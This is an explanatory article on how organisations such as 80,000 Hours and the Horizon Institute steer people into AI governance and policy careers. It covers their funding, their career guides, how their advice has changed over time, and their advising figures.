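# Steering people into AI governance and policy careers: career guides, advising, job boards and headhunting

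## Why organisations recruit people into AI policy, and who does it

AI governance is the set of laws, policies, institutions and norms that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence, and the work of designing them. Since the late 2010s, a handful of non-profit organisations have tried to move capable people into that work. They publish career guides, advise people one to one, run job boards, headhunt for employers, and pay for fellowships in government offices and think tanks. Most have roots in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the ways of doing the most good, or in AI safety, a research field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm.

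### The jobs

The jobs have little in common apart from their subject. Legislative staff draft bills, write questions for hearings and brief the politician they work for. Civil servants turn statutes into detailed rules, decide which computer chips companies may export, and buy AI systems for their own departments. Researchers at think tanks study policy and publish proposals. They have more time but less power, because their influence depends on whether officials take up their ideas. Standards bodies are committees, with many members from industry, that agree on technical specifications. Following a standard is usually voluntary, but a law can give it force by presuming that companies which follow it comply with the law, as the European Union's AI Act does. Company policy teams help write a developer's internal safety rules and argue its case to legislators.

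In 2022, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy funded a group of technology policy fellows who went to Washington institutions including a Senate Commerce subcommittee, the office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Brookings Institution. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), a notice for the 2027 round of the same fellowship, lists the State Department, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party among past hosts. The fellowship has tracks for the executive branch, Congress and think tanks, but none for standards bodies or companies.

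### The case for recruiting

Governments find it hard to hire people who understand the technology. According to Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation written for donors, fewer than 1 per cent of people who finish a PhD in AI enter government, where hiring is slow and hard to navigate and technologists are paid much less than at companies. That figure doesn't measure how many specialists a ministry needs, and many policy jobs don't require a doctorate. The fellowship that Binghamton University advertised, for example, has taken historians, lawyers and doctors as well as engineers.

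Remco Zwetsloot, a political scientist who co-founded the organisation that now runs that fellowship, gave a more useful account of the obstacle in an interview with The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). In 2019 he was hiring for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. Applicants with deep technical knowledge but no policy experience seemed risky, so it was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. On this account, plenty of technologists would accept a public salary, but they and the hiring managers move in different professional circles and never find each other. A go-between can fix that cheaply, but only for small numbers of people. Zwetsloot said that fellowships are not a long-term solution and that government needs the capacity in-house.

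The career service 80,000 Hours instead bases its case on risk. In a 2025 strategy announcement, it said that AI companies could plausibly develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2030. AGI has no agreed definition, but the term usually means an AI system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. It added that the dangers are large and that people have so far done fairly little to reduce them. An extra person should make more difference in a field with few workers, because the most useful tasks are still undone. Later changes to a rule also start from its first version, and 80,000 Hours argued that there is a window for influence now, before governments settle the relevant laws and norms.

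The argument from timing is strongest for people who could do useful work almost at once. If AGI arrives by 2030, a graduate who takes a junior post in 2026 has about four years to become influential, which is not long in a civil service. If it arrives decades later, there is time for a whole career, but less reason to hurry. 80,000 Hours accepted part of this when it suggested that readers consider planning for their work to have an effect sooner.

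Arguments from expertise and from risk also justify recruiting different people. A legislature that lacks expertise gains from anyone who knows the subject, whatever their opinions, and Founders Pledge presents technical literacy as a protection against both too much regulation and too little. Someone who fears a catastrophe would rather recruit people who share the fear. Both arguments depend on the field having a greater shortage of people than of jobs, and many unsuccessful applicants would dispute that it does.

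### 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours, the largest of the career services, is named after the number of hours in a typical working life. According to the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism, Ben Todd and William MacAskill founded it in July 2011 and at first called it High Impact Careers. In its early years it strongly emphasised "earning to give", taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the salary. From around 2015 it gave more weight to direct work in research, advocacy and policy, which made it a recruiter for fields such as AI governance. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours reported that its staff and contractors grew from 14.7 full-time equivalents in 2020 to 36.8 in 2024, and its costs from $3.2 million to $10.4 million.

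80,000 Hours runs six programmes. Its website, podcast and video teams mainly inform people, while its advising, job board and headhunting teams mainly help them into roles. For most of its history it covered many causes, including global health, farm animals, nuclear war and AI. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but until its 2025 announcement its programmes could differ in how much attention they gave the subject. It said it would keep its old articles online, stop writing new ones on topics with no bearing on AGI, raise the bar for listing jobs unrelated to AGI, and expand its headhunting.

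One commenter objected that the movement could not easily replace a trusted careers service that covered many causes and had been refined over thirteen years, and that the AGI work should have gone to a separately named sister organisation. The commenter also doubted that the narrowing made sense even for someone who expects AGI within five years, since the world would still need specialists in nuclear weapons and pandemics. 80,000 Hours staff replied that they had considered a separate website and might still build one, but that they were deciding how to use their existing staff and website, and the site did not convey the urgency they felt. They also said that the new strategy includes work on pandemics or nuclear risk wherever it helps the arrival of AGI go better. Much of the disagreement is about how soon AGI will arrive and how much would be lost if the forecast proved wrong, and 80,000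 Hours itself described the move as a bet.

Until 2025, 80,000 Hours was a project of the Effective Ventures Foundation, a charity that housed several effective altruist groups. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried had been one of the movement's best-known donors, collapsed in late 2022. The chief executive of 80,000 Hours left to run the parent charity for a time, and interim leaders ran the organisation for more than a year until Niel Bowerman took the post in January 2024. 80,000 Hours completed its separation from Effective Ventures on 1 April 2025. A new British company, 80,000 Hours Limited, runs the programmes, and a charity, the 80,000 Hours Foundation, handles donations and owns the intellectual property. In its review, 80,000 Hours said it expected the change to give it more legal, financial and reputational independence.

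80,000 Hours still depends financially on one funder. According to its *Our donors* list, it had received about £45 million by January 2026, of which over £20 million came from Coefficient Giving, the name that Open Philanthropy took in late 2025. Coefficient Giving's main funders are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. No other donor on the list has given more than £2 million. Open Philanthropy's own records are more exact, listing thirteen grants to 80,000 Hours that total about $39.4 million. At $1.30 to the pound, that would be some £30 million, or two-thirds of all the money 80,000 Hours had raised. Four of the thirteen grants, totalling $10.6 million, were for marketing.

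### The Horizon Institute for Public Service

Horizon began as a project of the same funder, Open Philanthropy, which first advertised the fellowship under its own name. It offered training, mentoring and a fully funded post of six or twelve months in or around Washington. According to Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)*, Open Philanthropy recommended $2,869,940 for the 2022 group, with some of the money going to host organisations and some to fellows. Zwetsloot ran the project and, after one round, turned it into an independent non-profit. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he had no charity of his own when he started, and that he knew Open Philanthropy because it was also the main funder of the Georgetown think tank where he worked.

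Horizon recruits specialists in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies, trains them part-time, helps them find a host office and pays them while they work there. It also runs a career website, emergingtechpolicy.org, and, according to 80,000 Hours' *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a career accelerator for AI policy. Horizon takes no policy positions. Zwetsloot said that it turns down donors who want to use the fellowship to bring about a particular policy, and that fellows and their hosts decide what the fellows work on. Critics doubt that this is enough, and the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* is one example of such criticism.

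Horizon has gained more funders since its launch, but outsiders can't easily tell whose money it receives. The Chronicle of Philanthropy named the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation as early supporters besides Open Philanthropy. The largest 2024 grants listed in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a digest of American tax filings, are $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. Both manage donor-advised funds, accounts from which individuals give to charities of their choice, and the filings don't identify those individuals.

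### Smaller services

Several smaller organisations offer career help to people whom 80,000 Hours does not focus on or lacks the capacity to help. Probably Good advises on careers across many causes, and 80,000 Hours mentioned it in the 2025 announcement as one of the places that still serve people with other priorities. Successif coaches and trains mid-career professionals and tries to match them with jobs. High Impact Professionals, also aimed at people with some experience, keeps a directory of candidates and runs a course for people considering a change.

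High Impact Professionals and Training for Good are much smaller than 80,000 Hours. Open Philanthropy lists a 2025 grant of $251,110 to High Impact Professionals for general support, about a fortieth of what 80,000 Hours spent in 2024. The same list includes $461,069 for Training for Good, which runs a technology policy fellowship aimed at the European Union.

### From reader to job holder

An engineer who has never thought about working in policy has to go through roughly five steps before she gets a job in AI governance. Each of the services addresses one or two of them.

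1. She hears of the field. Advertising, videos and free books do this work. 80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million on social media advertisements and YouTube sponsorships over two and a half years, then cut back in 2025 after an internal analysis found that the advertisements did not attract its most promising users cheaply enough.
2. She considers it for herself. Career guides, long podcast interviews and career reviews (published assessments of a career path, with its likely impact and the kind of person it suits) help her to judge whether the work matters and whether she would be good at it.
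3. She gets advice. An adviser at 80,000 Hours, Successif or Probably Good talks through her options and may introduce her to people in the field.
4. She finds a vacancy. A job board shows her what is open. Headhunting starts from the other end: the employer asks for names, and hers may be on the list.
5. She gets the job and stays. Fellowships do most here, because they train her, help her to find a host office, pay her salary and afterwards help her to look for a permanent post.

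Few people take the steps in this order. A headhunter can put forward somebody who has never looked at a job board, and a fellowship supplies training and contacts that another applicant would have to find alone. The numbers fall sharply between the early steps and the later ones. The 80,000 Hours website had 6.6 million visits in 2024, and its advisers held 1,317 calls. One person may use four or five services before she starts work. Each organisation can truthfully report that it helped her, so adding up their reports would count her several times.

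### Placement, counterfactual, replaceability and career capital

A placement is a case in which someone takes a job and the helper credits their own help. For example, if Maria's neighbour tells her that the local school needs a maths teacher, and she applies and gets the job, the neighbour could count that as a placement.

The counterfactual is what would have happened without the tip. Perhaps Maria read the school's advertisements every week and would have applied anyway, in which case the neighbour changed nothing. But if she would never have heard of the job without the neighbour, the placement is counterfactual, and the neighbour can fairly claim to have caused it.

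Replaceability is the degree to which the school would have filled the post with someone equally good if Maria had not taken it. Suppose Maria had an even chance of finding the job without the tip, and the runner-up would have taught 90 per cent as well as she did. On average, the tip then gained the pupils half of 10 per cent, or 5 per cent, of a teacher's work. A fuller account would add the value of whatever the runner-up went on to do elsewhere and subtract the value of the work Maria gave up.

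Career capital is the skills, references, contacts and savings that people gain from a job and can use to do better work later. It can justify taking a job that achieves little by itself, and much early-career advice in AI policy is based on it.

Organisations define "placement" differently. 80,000 Hours counts volunteer projects and grants as well as jobs in its job board figures. Horizon uses the word for a fellow's temporary post in a host office, with a salary paid by Horizon.

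## Career guides and career reviews

A career guide can reach people whom no adviser has time to meet, because showing a web page to another reader costs nothing extra. But its writer knows nothing about the individual reader, so the guide has to explain both what to do and how to work out whether the advice applies.

80,000 Hours publishes a general career guide and a series of career reviews, each covering one path. A reader who already has AI policy in mind will get more from the reviews. The second edition of the guide came out in 2023, eight years after the first. It changed the advice on career capital, added more on avoiding harm, and used Sam Bankman-Fried as a cautionary tale. A fully rewritten book followed on 26 May 2026, and Ben Todd discussed it that day on *Your Biggest Lever*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

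### What a review contains

An 80,000 Hours career review opens with a short summary, a list of pros and cons, and the facts most likely to rule a reader out. It then includes a verdict and a line on how thoroughly the organisation looked into the path. The longer text covers the case for the work, who does well in it, how it can go wrong, specific employers and suggested next steps.

Personal fit, meaning how well a particular person is likely to do in a job, is the hardest thing to convey in a career guide. In a 2023 review of AI governance careers, 80,000 Hours suggested small tests of fit: an internship, a class in machine learning, conversations with people already in the job, or a short piece of independent research sent to experts for comment. It advised most readers to give up the research after a month or so unless they had funding or real encouragement. It also wrote that applying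 widely to research institutions and getting no promising offers may be a significant sign that someone would not thrive there. That inference is weak where vacancies are scarce, because if a think tank receives 50 good applications for two posts, it turns away 48 people who could have done the work.

A career review's stated depth of investigation describes the effort behind it and is not a measure of its accuracy. 80,000 Hours labels its current review of US government work "medium-depth". It gave more detail about an earlier article, *Working in US AI policy* (2019), in an EA Forum announcement, which said it had talked to three senior US officials, three federal employees working on science and technology, three congressional staffers, and some researchers, former advisers and foundation staff. Such people know how the work is done, but they also have reason to believe that it matters.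 *Working in US AI policy* reports that most of the mid-level and senior federal employees 80,000 Hours spoke to could describe a way they had done a lot of good in their jobs, but that 80,000 Hours had not been able to check their stories.

### A current review, step by step

80,000 Hours published *AI policy in the US government* in the run-up to the 2026 midterm elections. It rates this path "Recommended", by which it means that the path may be the best one for a reader who is well suited to it.

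80,000 Hours argues that the US federal government's decisions will affect AI everywhere because it can regulate Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as well as key parts of the chip supply chain. It also argues that good ideas are often less scarce than people who can carry them out. Someone has to draft sound legislation, work through the politics between agencies and turn a bill into enforceable rules. Its example is the opioid epidemic. Congress passed major laws in 2016 and 2018, but they dealt mainly with prescriptions, while illegally produced fentanyl drove an increase in deaths that continued through 2022. The example shows that a popular law can fail to address a changing problem. It is weaker evidence that more talented staff would have prevented the mistake, because 80,000 Hours doesn't show that a shortage of talent caused it.

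The advice differs between branches of government. In Congress, a common path starts in the personal office of a member who is active on AI and leads to a committee's staff, who do more of the drafting. 80,000 Hours describes the Senate Commerce Committee as particularly active on AI, and thinks people underrate the appropriations committees, which control agency budgets. In the executive branch, political appointees set direction but leave with the administration that chose them. Civil servants stay, but 80,000 Hours generally advises against starting in a low-level post because promotion is slow. State governments move faster and attract fewer applicants, though a federal law could override their work. People often work at contractors such as RAND while their party is out of power.

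80,000 Hours advises readers who aren't ready to apply to write online about AI policy, go to conferences, and get a credential that shows they understand the technology, such as a technical degree or a job at an AI company. It says 20 to 30 informational chats over coffee aren't unusual for someone trying to enter a new field in Washington. It also suggests joining an election campaign, since a winning candidate will need staff, and describes fellowships as among the best ways in because they combine money, training and contacts. The page links to the organisation's own job board and advising service.

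80,000 Hours warns that policy careers will not suit many people. Most federal jobs require US citizenship and living in Washington or spending a lot of time there. Foreigners can work at many think tanks, and green card holders can get some congressional jobs, though with more difficulty. Jobs that need a security clearance generally exclude current users of illegal drugs, including marijuana in states that have legalised it. Many jobs are partisan, and even a past donation can tie a person to one party. This warning conflicts somewhat with the suggestion to join a campaign, which ties a person to a party more firmly than a donation does. The hours are often long, job security is low, and colleagues and bosses change frequently. 80,000 Hours suggests research or technical work for people who find networking and status-seeking draining.

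The review also warns that a well-meaning official can make things worse. She might turn AI safety into the cause of one political camp, give the impression that the risks are under control when they aren't, or help to block a technology that would have done a lot of good. 80,000 Hours points out that a bad government policy is much harder to reverse than a misguided think tank report. It advises people to rule out actions with a large downside, get training and take on projects that match their abilities. This advice is sensible but too general to help a staffer judge whether a particular bill would do harm, and 80,000 Hours accepts that she may never find out.

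### From research to government

The current emphasis on carrying out policy reverses 80,000 Hours' advice from 2017. In June of that year it published a guide by Miles Brundage, then a researcher at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* (Brundage, 2017) described four kinds of role: research, work inside governments and companies, advocacy, and recruiting other people into the field. Wiblin also interviewed Brundage for the first episode of the organisation's podcast, *the world's desperate need for AI strategists and policy experts* (Wiblin, 2017).

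Brundage recommended research to those with the background for it. He estimated that less than 10 per cent of work on AI policy dealt with the highly capable systems of the future, and there were few good proposals for advocates to promote. He thought it would probably be years before putting long-term policy into practice became especially important, and others could spend that time gaining experience. He expected some of them to rise quickly because the field had so few people. He suggested reading about three AI papers a week. He said that anyone who found everything on his reading list boring should take that as a bad sign about their fit for the work.

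Niel Bowerman, now the chief executive of 80,000 Hours, wrote the next major piece, which pointed readers towards the US government. 80,000 Hours published it in January 2019 and last updated it in July 2023. Bowerman argued that companies or countries racing to build advanced AI might neglect safety, and that governments could start or prevent such a race. Officials had also complained to 80,000 Hours that they couldn't find people who understood AI. He saw room for hundreds of Americans to build expertise, particularly those who could get into a top graduate school. 80,000 Hours made him its in-house specialist on AI policy careers so that he could help such readers individually.

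The 2023 version explains the figure of "hundreds". 80,000 Hours guessed that at least 20 senior offices would deal with advanced AI and that each should have someone who understood it. It also guessed that one entrant in ten would reach a senior post, so filling 20 posts would take 200 entrants. The total depends heavily on both guesses. If only one entrant in fifty reached a senior post, filling the same 20 posts would take 1,000.

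80,000 Hours also divided the federal government's discretionary budget by the number of political appointees, about 4,000, and got $425 million a year for each. It warned that this counts the same money several times, because appointees share control with their superiors and subordinates. It wrote that the median person on this path would have little social impact, and that the case for the path rested on a small chance of a very large effect. A reader who accepts this reasoning can't learn much from her own career about whether the advice was good, because she would probably have little impact either way.

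Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, criticised the article soon after it appeared, although 80,000 Hours thanks him in its notes for comments. Wiblin, Bowerman and their colleague Michelle Hutchinson discussed his critique, and the value of government jobs more generally, at the end of the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *whether policy has a hope of keeping up with AI advances*. Earlier in the episode, Clark described a route into policy work that didn't depend on a famous law school. He said companies usually send officials a lobbyist or former politician who doesn't understand the technology well enough, while the engineers don't know how Washington works. He spent perhaps half his time translating between the technical and policy sides. He urged listeners to start newsletters on narrow areas of AI policy, because staffers kept telling him they needed more to read, but admitted he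 was biased because he wrote a newsletter himself.

In the same episode, Brundage, who had joined OpenAI by then, took back part of his guide. He had divided AI policy into short-term issues, such as driverless cars, and long-term ones, such as superintelligent machines. He now called the distinction "super overblown" and said he was guilty of spreading it through 80,000 Hours. His reasons were that both sets of problems seemed to involve the same companies and possibly the same policies, and that AI looked likely to advance more gradually than people had assumed.

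In 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI a political subject, 80,000 Hours rewrote its advice again. It now divided the work into government, research, industry, advocacy, auditing of AI companies, and international coordination. It still wanted research, but mainly concrete proposals that a government could adopt, and it passed on a warning from several experts that much AI governance research might prove useless. It told people early in their careers to build skills and contacts rather than aim for a particular influential job. That year it counted AI governance among its few top-recommended paths.

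80,000 Hours had previously recommended the field partly because few people worked in it. Once the field had gained attention, 80,000 Hours argued that policymakers had become more open to regulation, so each person could achieve more, and that the new attention might not go to the worst risks. Both points are plausible, but an organisation that keeps recommending a field as it gains attention needs to say how crowded it would have to become before the advice changed. In the US article, 80,000 Hours accepted that returns would diminish as more people entered, but said the field was a long way from that point.

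In the revised US article, 80,000 Hours also advised readers to prefer a policy job at a leading AI company to one of similar seniority in Washington. It reasoned that the companies mattered more to AI in the short term, that they had fewer senior staff, so each senior employee had more say, and that moving into government later would be fairly easy. The drawbacks are that the employee helps a company whose products she may consider dangerous, and that her judgement may shift. 80,000 Hours acknowledged the second drawback in its governance review of the same year, writing that people with strong connections to AI companies may find it hard to conclude that development should slow down or stop.

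The 2026 review mentions company jobs as one way to gain a credential and no longer puts them ahead of government. On a separate page, *What should you do next?*, 80,000 Hours tells staff of the leading companies that their expertise and influence may disappear soon. Its examples of people who used theirs include Jade Leung, who left OpenAI and became chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute.

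Narrower guides are now available. 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape*, from November 2025, compares institutions by their formal power, such as control of money or rules, and their informal power, such as having a senator's trust. It also advises readers to prepare for "policy windows", short periods when a crisis or discovery makes new laws possible. A companion to the 2026 government review covers policy research, and 80,000 Hours covers electoral politics separately. In 2017 Brundage treated most jobs in state government as a way to gain experience, with California as the main exception, but 80,000 Hours now thinks state policy can matter in its own right.

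Advice on credentials has changed less than the AGI forecasts behind it. In 2023 80,000 Hours recommended a law degree from Yale or Harvard as one way into government, and in 2026 it still calls law degrees and policy master's degrees particularly useful. An American law degree normally takes three years, so a student who starts in autumn 2026 will have little time to use it if AGI arrives by 2030. Brundage (2024), in *FAQs and General Advice on AI Policy Careers*, put more weight on skills such as clear writing, command of the field's jargon and hands-on experiments with AI systems than on formal credentials. People can learn these skills in months, which makes them a better fit if AGI is expected soon, although a hiring manager can check a degree more quickly than a skill.

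### Horizon's practical guides

Horizon's free career website, emergingtechpolicy.org, is for people who are exploring or already pursuing a job in technology policy, and it focuses on how to get one. It profiles Congress, federal agencies and think tanks, and has guides to fields including AI, biosecurity and cybersecurity. Other guides cover networking, security clearances, jobs in state government and the position of foreign nationals.

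80,000 Hours relies on the site for this kind of detail. Its 2026 review links to Horizon's pages on clearances and on working in US policy as a foreigner instead of covering either at length. In *The US AI policy landscape*, it recommended Horizon's "expert-vetted guides" for practical advice on getting into government. This saves 80,000 Hours from tracking every change in the rules on clearances, and it lets a biologist who wants to work on pandemic policy use Horizon's pages without accepting any view about AGI. But the practical guides don't cover whether an AI policy job is a better use of her time than the laboratory, so she would have to go to 80,000 Hours for that or decide for herself.

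### Familiar employers and deference

These guides can steer readers towards organisations their writers already know. In the US article, 80,000 Hours listed eight research non-profits as places to work, including Open Philanthropy, which a footnote identified as 80,000 Hours' largest funder. Its 2026 review recommends a course by the training organisation BlueDot Impact, partly because former students have gone to RAND, the Georgetown think tank CSET and the Centre for the Governance of AI. The US article had listed all three as employers. Some of the people who comment on drafts come from the same circle. For help with the US article, 80,000 Hours thanked Remco Zwetsloot, who later founded Horizon, and Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, among others.

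The objection has less force for government employers, since the committees and agencies listed, from the House Judiciary Committee to the Department of Energy, are clearly not friends of a careers charity. It has more force outside government, where a young researcher depends on a few names to know which institutes are serious. In the governance review, 80,000 Hours said that leaving an employer off its list did not mean it advised against working there, and it invited readers to suggest others through a form. But readers with limited time will still apply to the employers listed.

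Geography also narrows the choice. When 80,000 Hours announced the 2019 article on the EA Forum, a commenter asked whether non-Americans could do similar work in the European Union. The answer was that such work would probably be valuable, but that few if any of the very top AI companies were based in the EU apart from DeepMind, which was in Britain, and Britain was about to leave. Four years later, 80,000 Hours still gave by far the most detail about US institutions and said it would like to broaden its coverage.

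A more general worry is that most readers can't judge for themselves whether Congress matters more than a standards body, so they take a guide's ranking on trust. If thousands do so, they apply for the same posts and share its mistakes. 80,000 Hours has this influence, at least inside its own movement, where respondents to a 2024 survey named it more often than anything else as important in getting them involved.

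Brundage and 80,000 Hours have both told readers to think for themselves. Brundage wrote that experts disagree widely about the future of AI and that readers should become critical observers in their own right. 80,000 Hours admitted in 2023 that there was no roadmap, and in 2026 it warned against relying on any single source, including its own review. But it also tells newcomers to draw on the field's accumulated wisdom, and Brundage told them to base their efforts on detailed discussion with experts. Some deference is reasonable for beginners, who can do damage by acting on a half-understood idea.

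People who follow a career guide can find that its advice later changes. Someone who organised her studies around Brundage's 2017 division between short-term and long-term policy saw him disown it less than two years later. 80,000 Hours no longer ranks first the kind of company job that someone might have taken on its 2023 advice. It marks old pages as out of date and links to newer ones, which helps new readers, but people who have already acted on the old advice may never see the correction. The safest advice to follow is whatever would be useful under any of the versions, such as learning how AI works, writing well and getting some experience in or near government.

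### Readers and advertising

80,000 Hours estimates that its website had 6.6 million visits in 2024 and that people spent about 157,000 hours reading it. These figures cover the whole site, so they don't show how many people read about AI policy, and someone who visits ten times is counted ten times. The table gives the reported figures, with reading time divided by visits in the third row.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
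|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website visits (millions) | 3.5 | 2.8 | 4.6 | 6.0 | 6.6 |
| Reading time (thousand hours) | 109 | 87 | 120 | 153 | 157 |
| Reading time per visit (seconds) | 113 | 110 | 94 | 92 | 86 |
| Podcast listening (thousand hours) | 129 | 196 | 275 | 306 | 375 |

Visits to the site nearly doubled in four years, while the average visit became a quarter shorter, falling to 86 seconds. Reading a career review takes about 15 minutes, so a minority of visitors must account for most of the serious reading. By 2024, people were spending more than twice as long listening to the podcast as reading the site.

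80,000 Hours' newsletter list doubled from about 279,000 subscribers at the end of 2022 to 563,000 two years later. The $4.8 million the organisation spent on advertisements and YouTube sponsorships probably produced some of this growth. On average the results met or exceeded its expectations, but in its analysis of 2025 it still judged the advertisements too expensive a way to find promising users.

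The two findings are compatible. An advertisement can bring in subscribers at a good price even if few of them are likely to move into the jobs that 80,000 Hours cares about. The fall in reading time per visit fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because regular users may have switched to the podcast. The analysis may also have come too early to show the advertisements' full effect. A student who first saw one in 2024 could take a policy job in 2028, and anyone evaluating the advertisements in 2025 would have to guess at that.

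In response to this result, 80,000 Hours planned to cut its marketing spending from about $3 million a year to about $1 million. It kept its free book programme, which had sent out about 32,000 copies in 2024, and shifted effort into making its own videos. The first long video, about the forecast scenario *AI 2027*, drew nearly two million views in a week. Like newsletter subscriptions, views don't measure whether anyone changed jobs. 80,000 Hours said in its 2025 review that it had not yet decided which measures to use for the video programme.

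## One-to-one career advising

One-to-one advising is meant for personal questions that a career review can't answer. For example, a lawyer may learn from a review that Congress needs staff who understand AI, but still not know whether to leave her firm this year. 80,000 Hours offers donor-funded advising for free. It says on its application page, *Talk through what's happening in AI*, that its advisers have spoken with more than 8,000 people.

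### From application to follow-up

The lawyer starts with a form that takes about ten minutes. Huon Porteous, who runs the career services team at 80,000 Hours, wrote that its only two substantive questions are which problems she thinks are most pressing and which careers she is considering. She doesn't need a background in AI or a finished plan, but 80,000 Hours wants applicants to make social impact a main career goal, approach it analytically, and already know some of the organisation's ideas. It currently looks for people who could make a big difference soon, which often means at least five years of work experience.

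Software makes the first assessment of each application, using criteria that 80,000 Hours developed from more than 20,000 applications staff had reviewed by hand and more than 6,000 calls. Where 80,000 Hours is highly confident that the software agrees with staff, it may act on the result without a human review. Staff check the system periodically, and applicants can ask for a second look. These checks compare the software with staff judgement, so they won't reveal mistakes that both make.

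The applicant hears back within two to three weeks. If accepted, she chooses an adviser and fills in a preparation document about what she means by positive impact, which areas she wants to work in and which careers appeal to her. Abigail Hoskin, then an adviser, wrote on the EA Forum that people consistently name this document as one of the most valuable parts of advising. Anyone can copy it and fill it in without applying, so some of the benefit is available without an adviser.

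The conversation takes place by video. Hoskin wrote that a call with someone early in her career usually begins with her current situation and what she would do by default. The adviser then asks her to set aside her skills briefly and consider what the world needs, before they return to the problems she could help with. They discuss long-term paths and any decision she faces now, and finish with steps for the next week, month and year. Someone already committed to AI policy might instead have to explain how she expects her work to have an effect. In *Open position*, a job advert from May 2026, 80,000 Hours sought advisers who could credibly challenge senior advisees in the advisees' own fields.

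After the call, the adviser may introduce the advisee to hiring managers, funders or possible collaborators. 80,000 Hours reports making over 1,500 of these introductions in a year, an average of roughly one per call. The advisee can also let 80,000 Hours recommend her to employers, and she gets an invitation to an online group for past advisees. Some advisers stay in touch. Porteous says that on a typical day an adviser spends about an hour preparing, three hours on calls and an hour following up with earlier advisees.

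The advert allows a rough estimate of the cost per call. It lists a London salary of £105,000 to £125,000 and a workload of 10 to 12 calls a week. At 10 calls a week for 45 weeks, the adviser's salary comes to between £230 and £280 per call. The actual pace has been slower. In its *Half-year update*, covering late 2025, 80,000 Hours planned about 300 calls for the next quarter with four advisers, or about six a week each, which would raise the figure to between £390 and £460. These figures exclude the cost of managers, software and the office.

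### What an adviser can add

An adviser can compare one person's record with what employers are asking for. 80,000 Hours says that organisations working on AI risk often find experienced people the hardest to hire, particularly in policy, law, operations and management. A lawyer who assumed she was too old to change fields, or knew too little about machine learning, might apply if an adviser told her this. An adviser can also tell her she would do more good by staying where she is. But a single call gives the adviser little evidence about whether she would draft legislation well.

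Contacts are harder to get from a website. Rosie Campbell, now managing director of Eleos AI, directly credits advising for her earlier job as assistant director of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at Berkeley. Cullen O'Keefe, research director at the Institute for Law & AI, works closer to policy but gives a less specific account, saying that advising showed him he had more options than he had thought. 80,000 Hours chose these testimonials, so they can't show how often a call leads to a job.

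Advisers don't usually edit CVs, review cover letters or rehearse interviews. Hoskin explained that the aim is to help advisees help the world, rather than win "zero-sum competitions for roles". If two equally good candidates want one Senate job, coaching one of them doesn't benefit the public. The argument is weaker for a career changer whose application doesn't make their relevant skills clear, because help with it could lead the employer to make a better choice.

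One commenter on Hoskin's post thought the advisers had too little professional experience. The current team includes Carrick Flynn, a lawyer who has worked on emerging technology and politics, and Jack Rafferty, who founded a charity that campaigns against lead poisoning and has worked with more than a dozen governments.

### Applications and calls

80,000 Hours has published five years of figures for its advising. The third row of the table divides calls by applications.

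| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 909 | 2,193 | 5,663 | 7,949 | 9,444 |
| Calls | 284 | 831 | 1,423 | 1,507 | 1,317 |
| Calls per 100 applications | 31 | 38 | 25 | 19 | 14 |
| Average usefulness rating (1–7) | 5.91 | 5.98 | 5.88 | 5.91 | 6.03 |

Applications grew tenfold in four years and calls less than fivefold, so calls fell from about 31 per cent of applications to 14 per cent. This ratio only approximates the acceptance rate, because some people whom 80,000 Hours accepts never book a call, others have more than one, and some who apply late in one year have their call the next. While applications are growing fast, that delay lowers the ratio relative to the true rate. In *Our advisors want to talk with more people than ever before*, an undated post from around 2021, 80,000 Hours said it spoke with about half of applicants, well above the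 table's 38 per cent for 2021.

The 2020 figure is also uncertain. In the summary of its previous review, 80,000 Hours reported three times as many one-to-one calls in 2022 as in 2020, but the newer table shows five times as many. It has changed how it tracks some figures since that review. If the older multiple is right, there were about 470 calls in 2020, or 52 for every 100 applications, and that rate has fallen even more steeply since.

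80,000 Hours named staffing as the main limit on growth. It has also raised its bar for accepting applicants, which it says cut the number of calls by about 20 per cent. It has begun offering calls to talented people who could contribute to AI safety soon, without waiting for them to apply. Porteous added that the bar is higher for applicants who aren't mainly interested in AI. So someone hoping to work on AI policy probably has better odds of being accepted than the overall ratio.

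80,000 Hours made this change because it expects AGI soon. The change disadvantages people who would have needed a decade to become useful, though 80,000 Hours still accepts some students.

### Rejected applicants and the AI adviser

Most applicants in 2024 did not get a call. 80,000 Hours often suggests someone else they could talk to, or sends them a book or other material, and they can apply again. It tells them that it makes mistakes, and that a rejection may only mean that no adviser knows of a suitable job or contact. Porteous knows of people who had successful careers in the field after 80,000 Hours turned them down. It once turned him down too, and he wrote that some of the rejections during his job search sapped all his momentum.

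In an earlier plan on the EA Forum, the advising team had called it "a big worry" that more people might fill in the form and never get a call. Applicants who are rejected without a specific reason can't tell whether they were considered a lost cause or seemed to need no help. A university teacher whom 80,000 Hours had just rejected asked under Hoskin's post which of the two it was.

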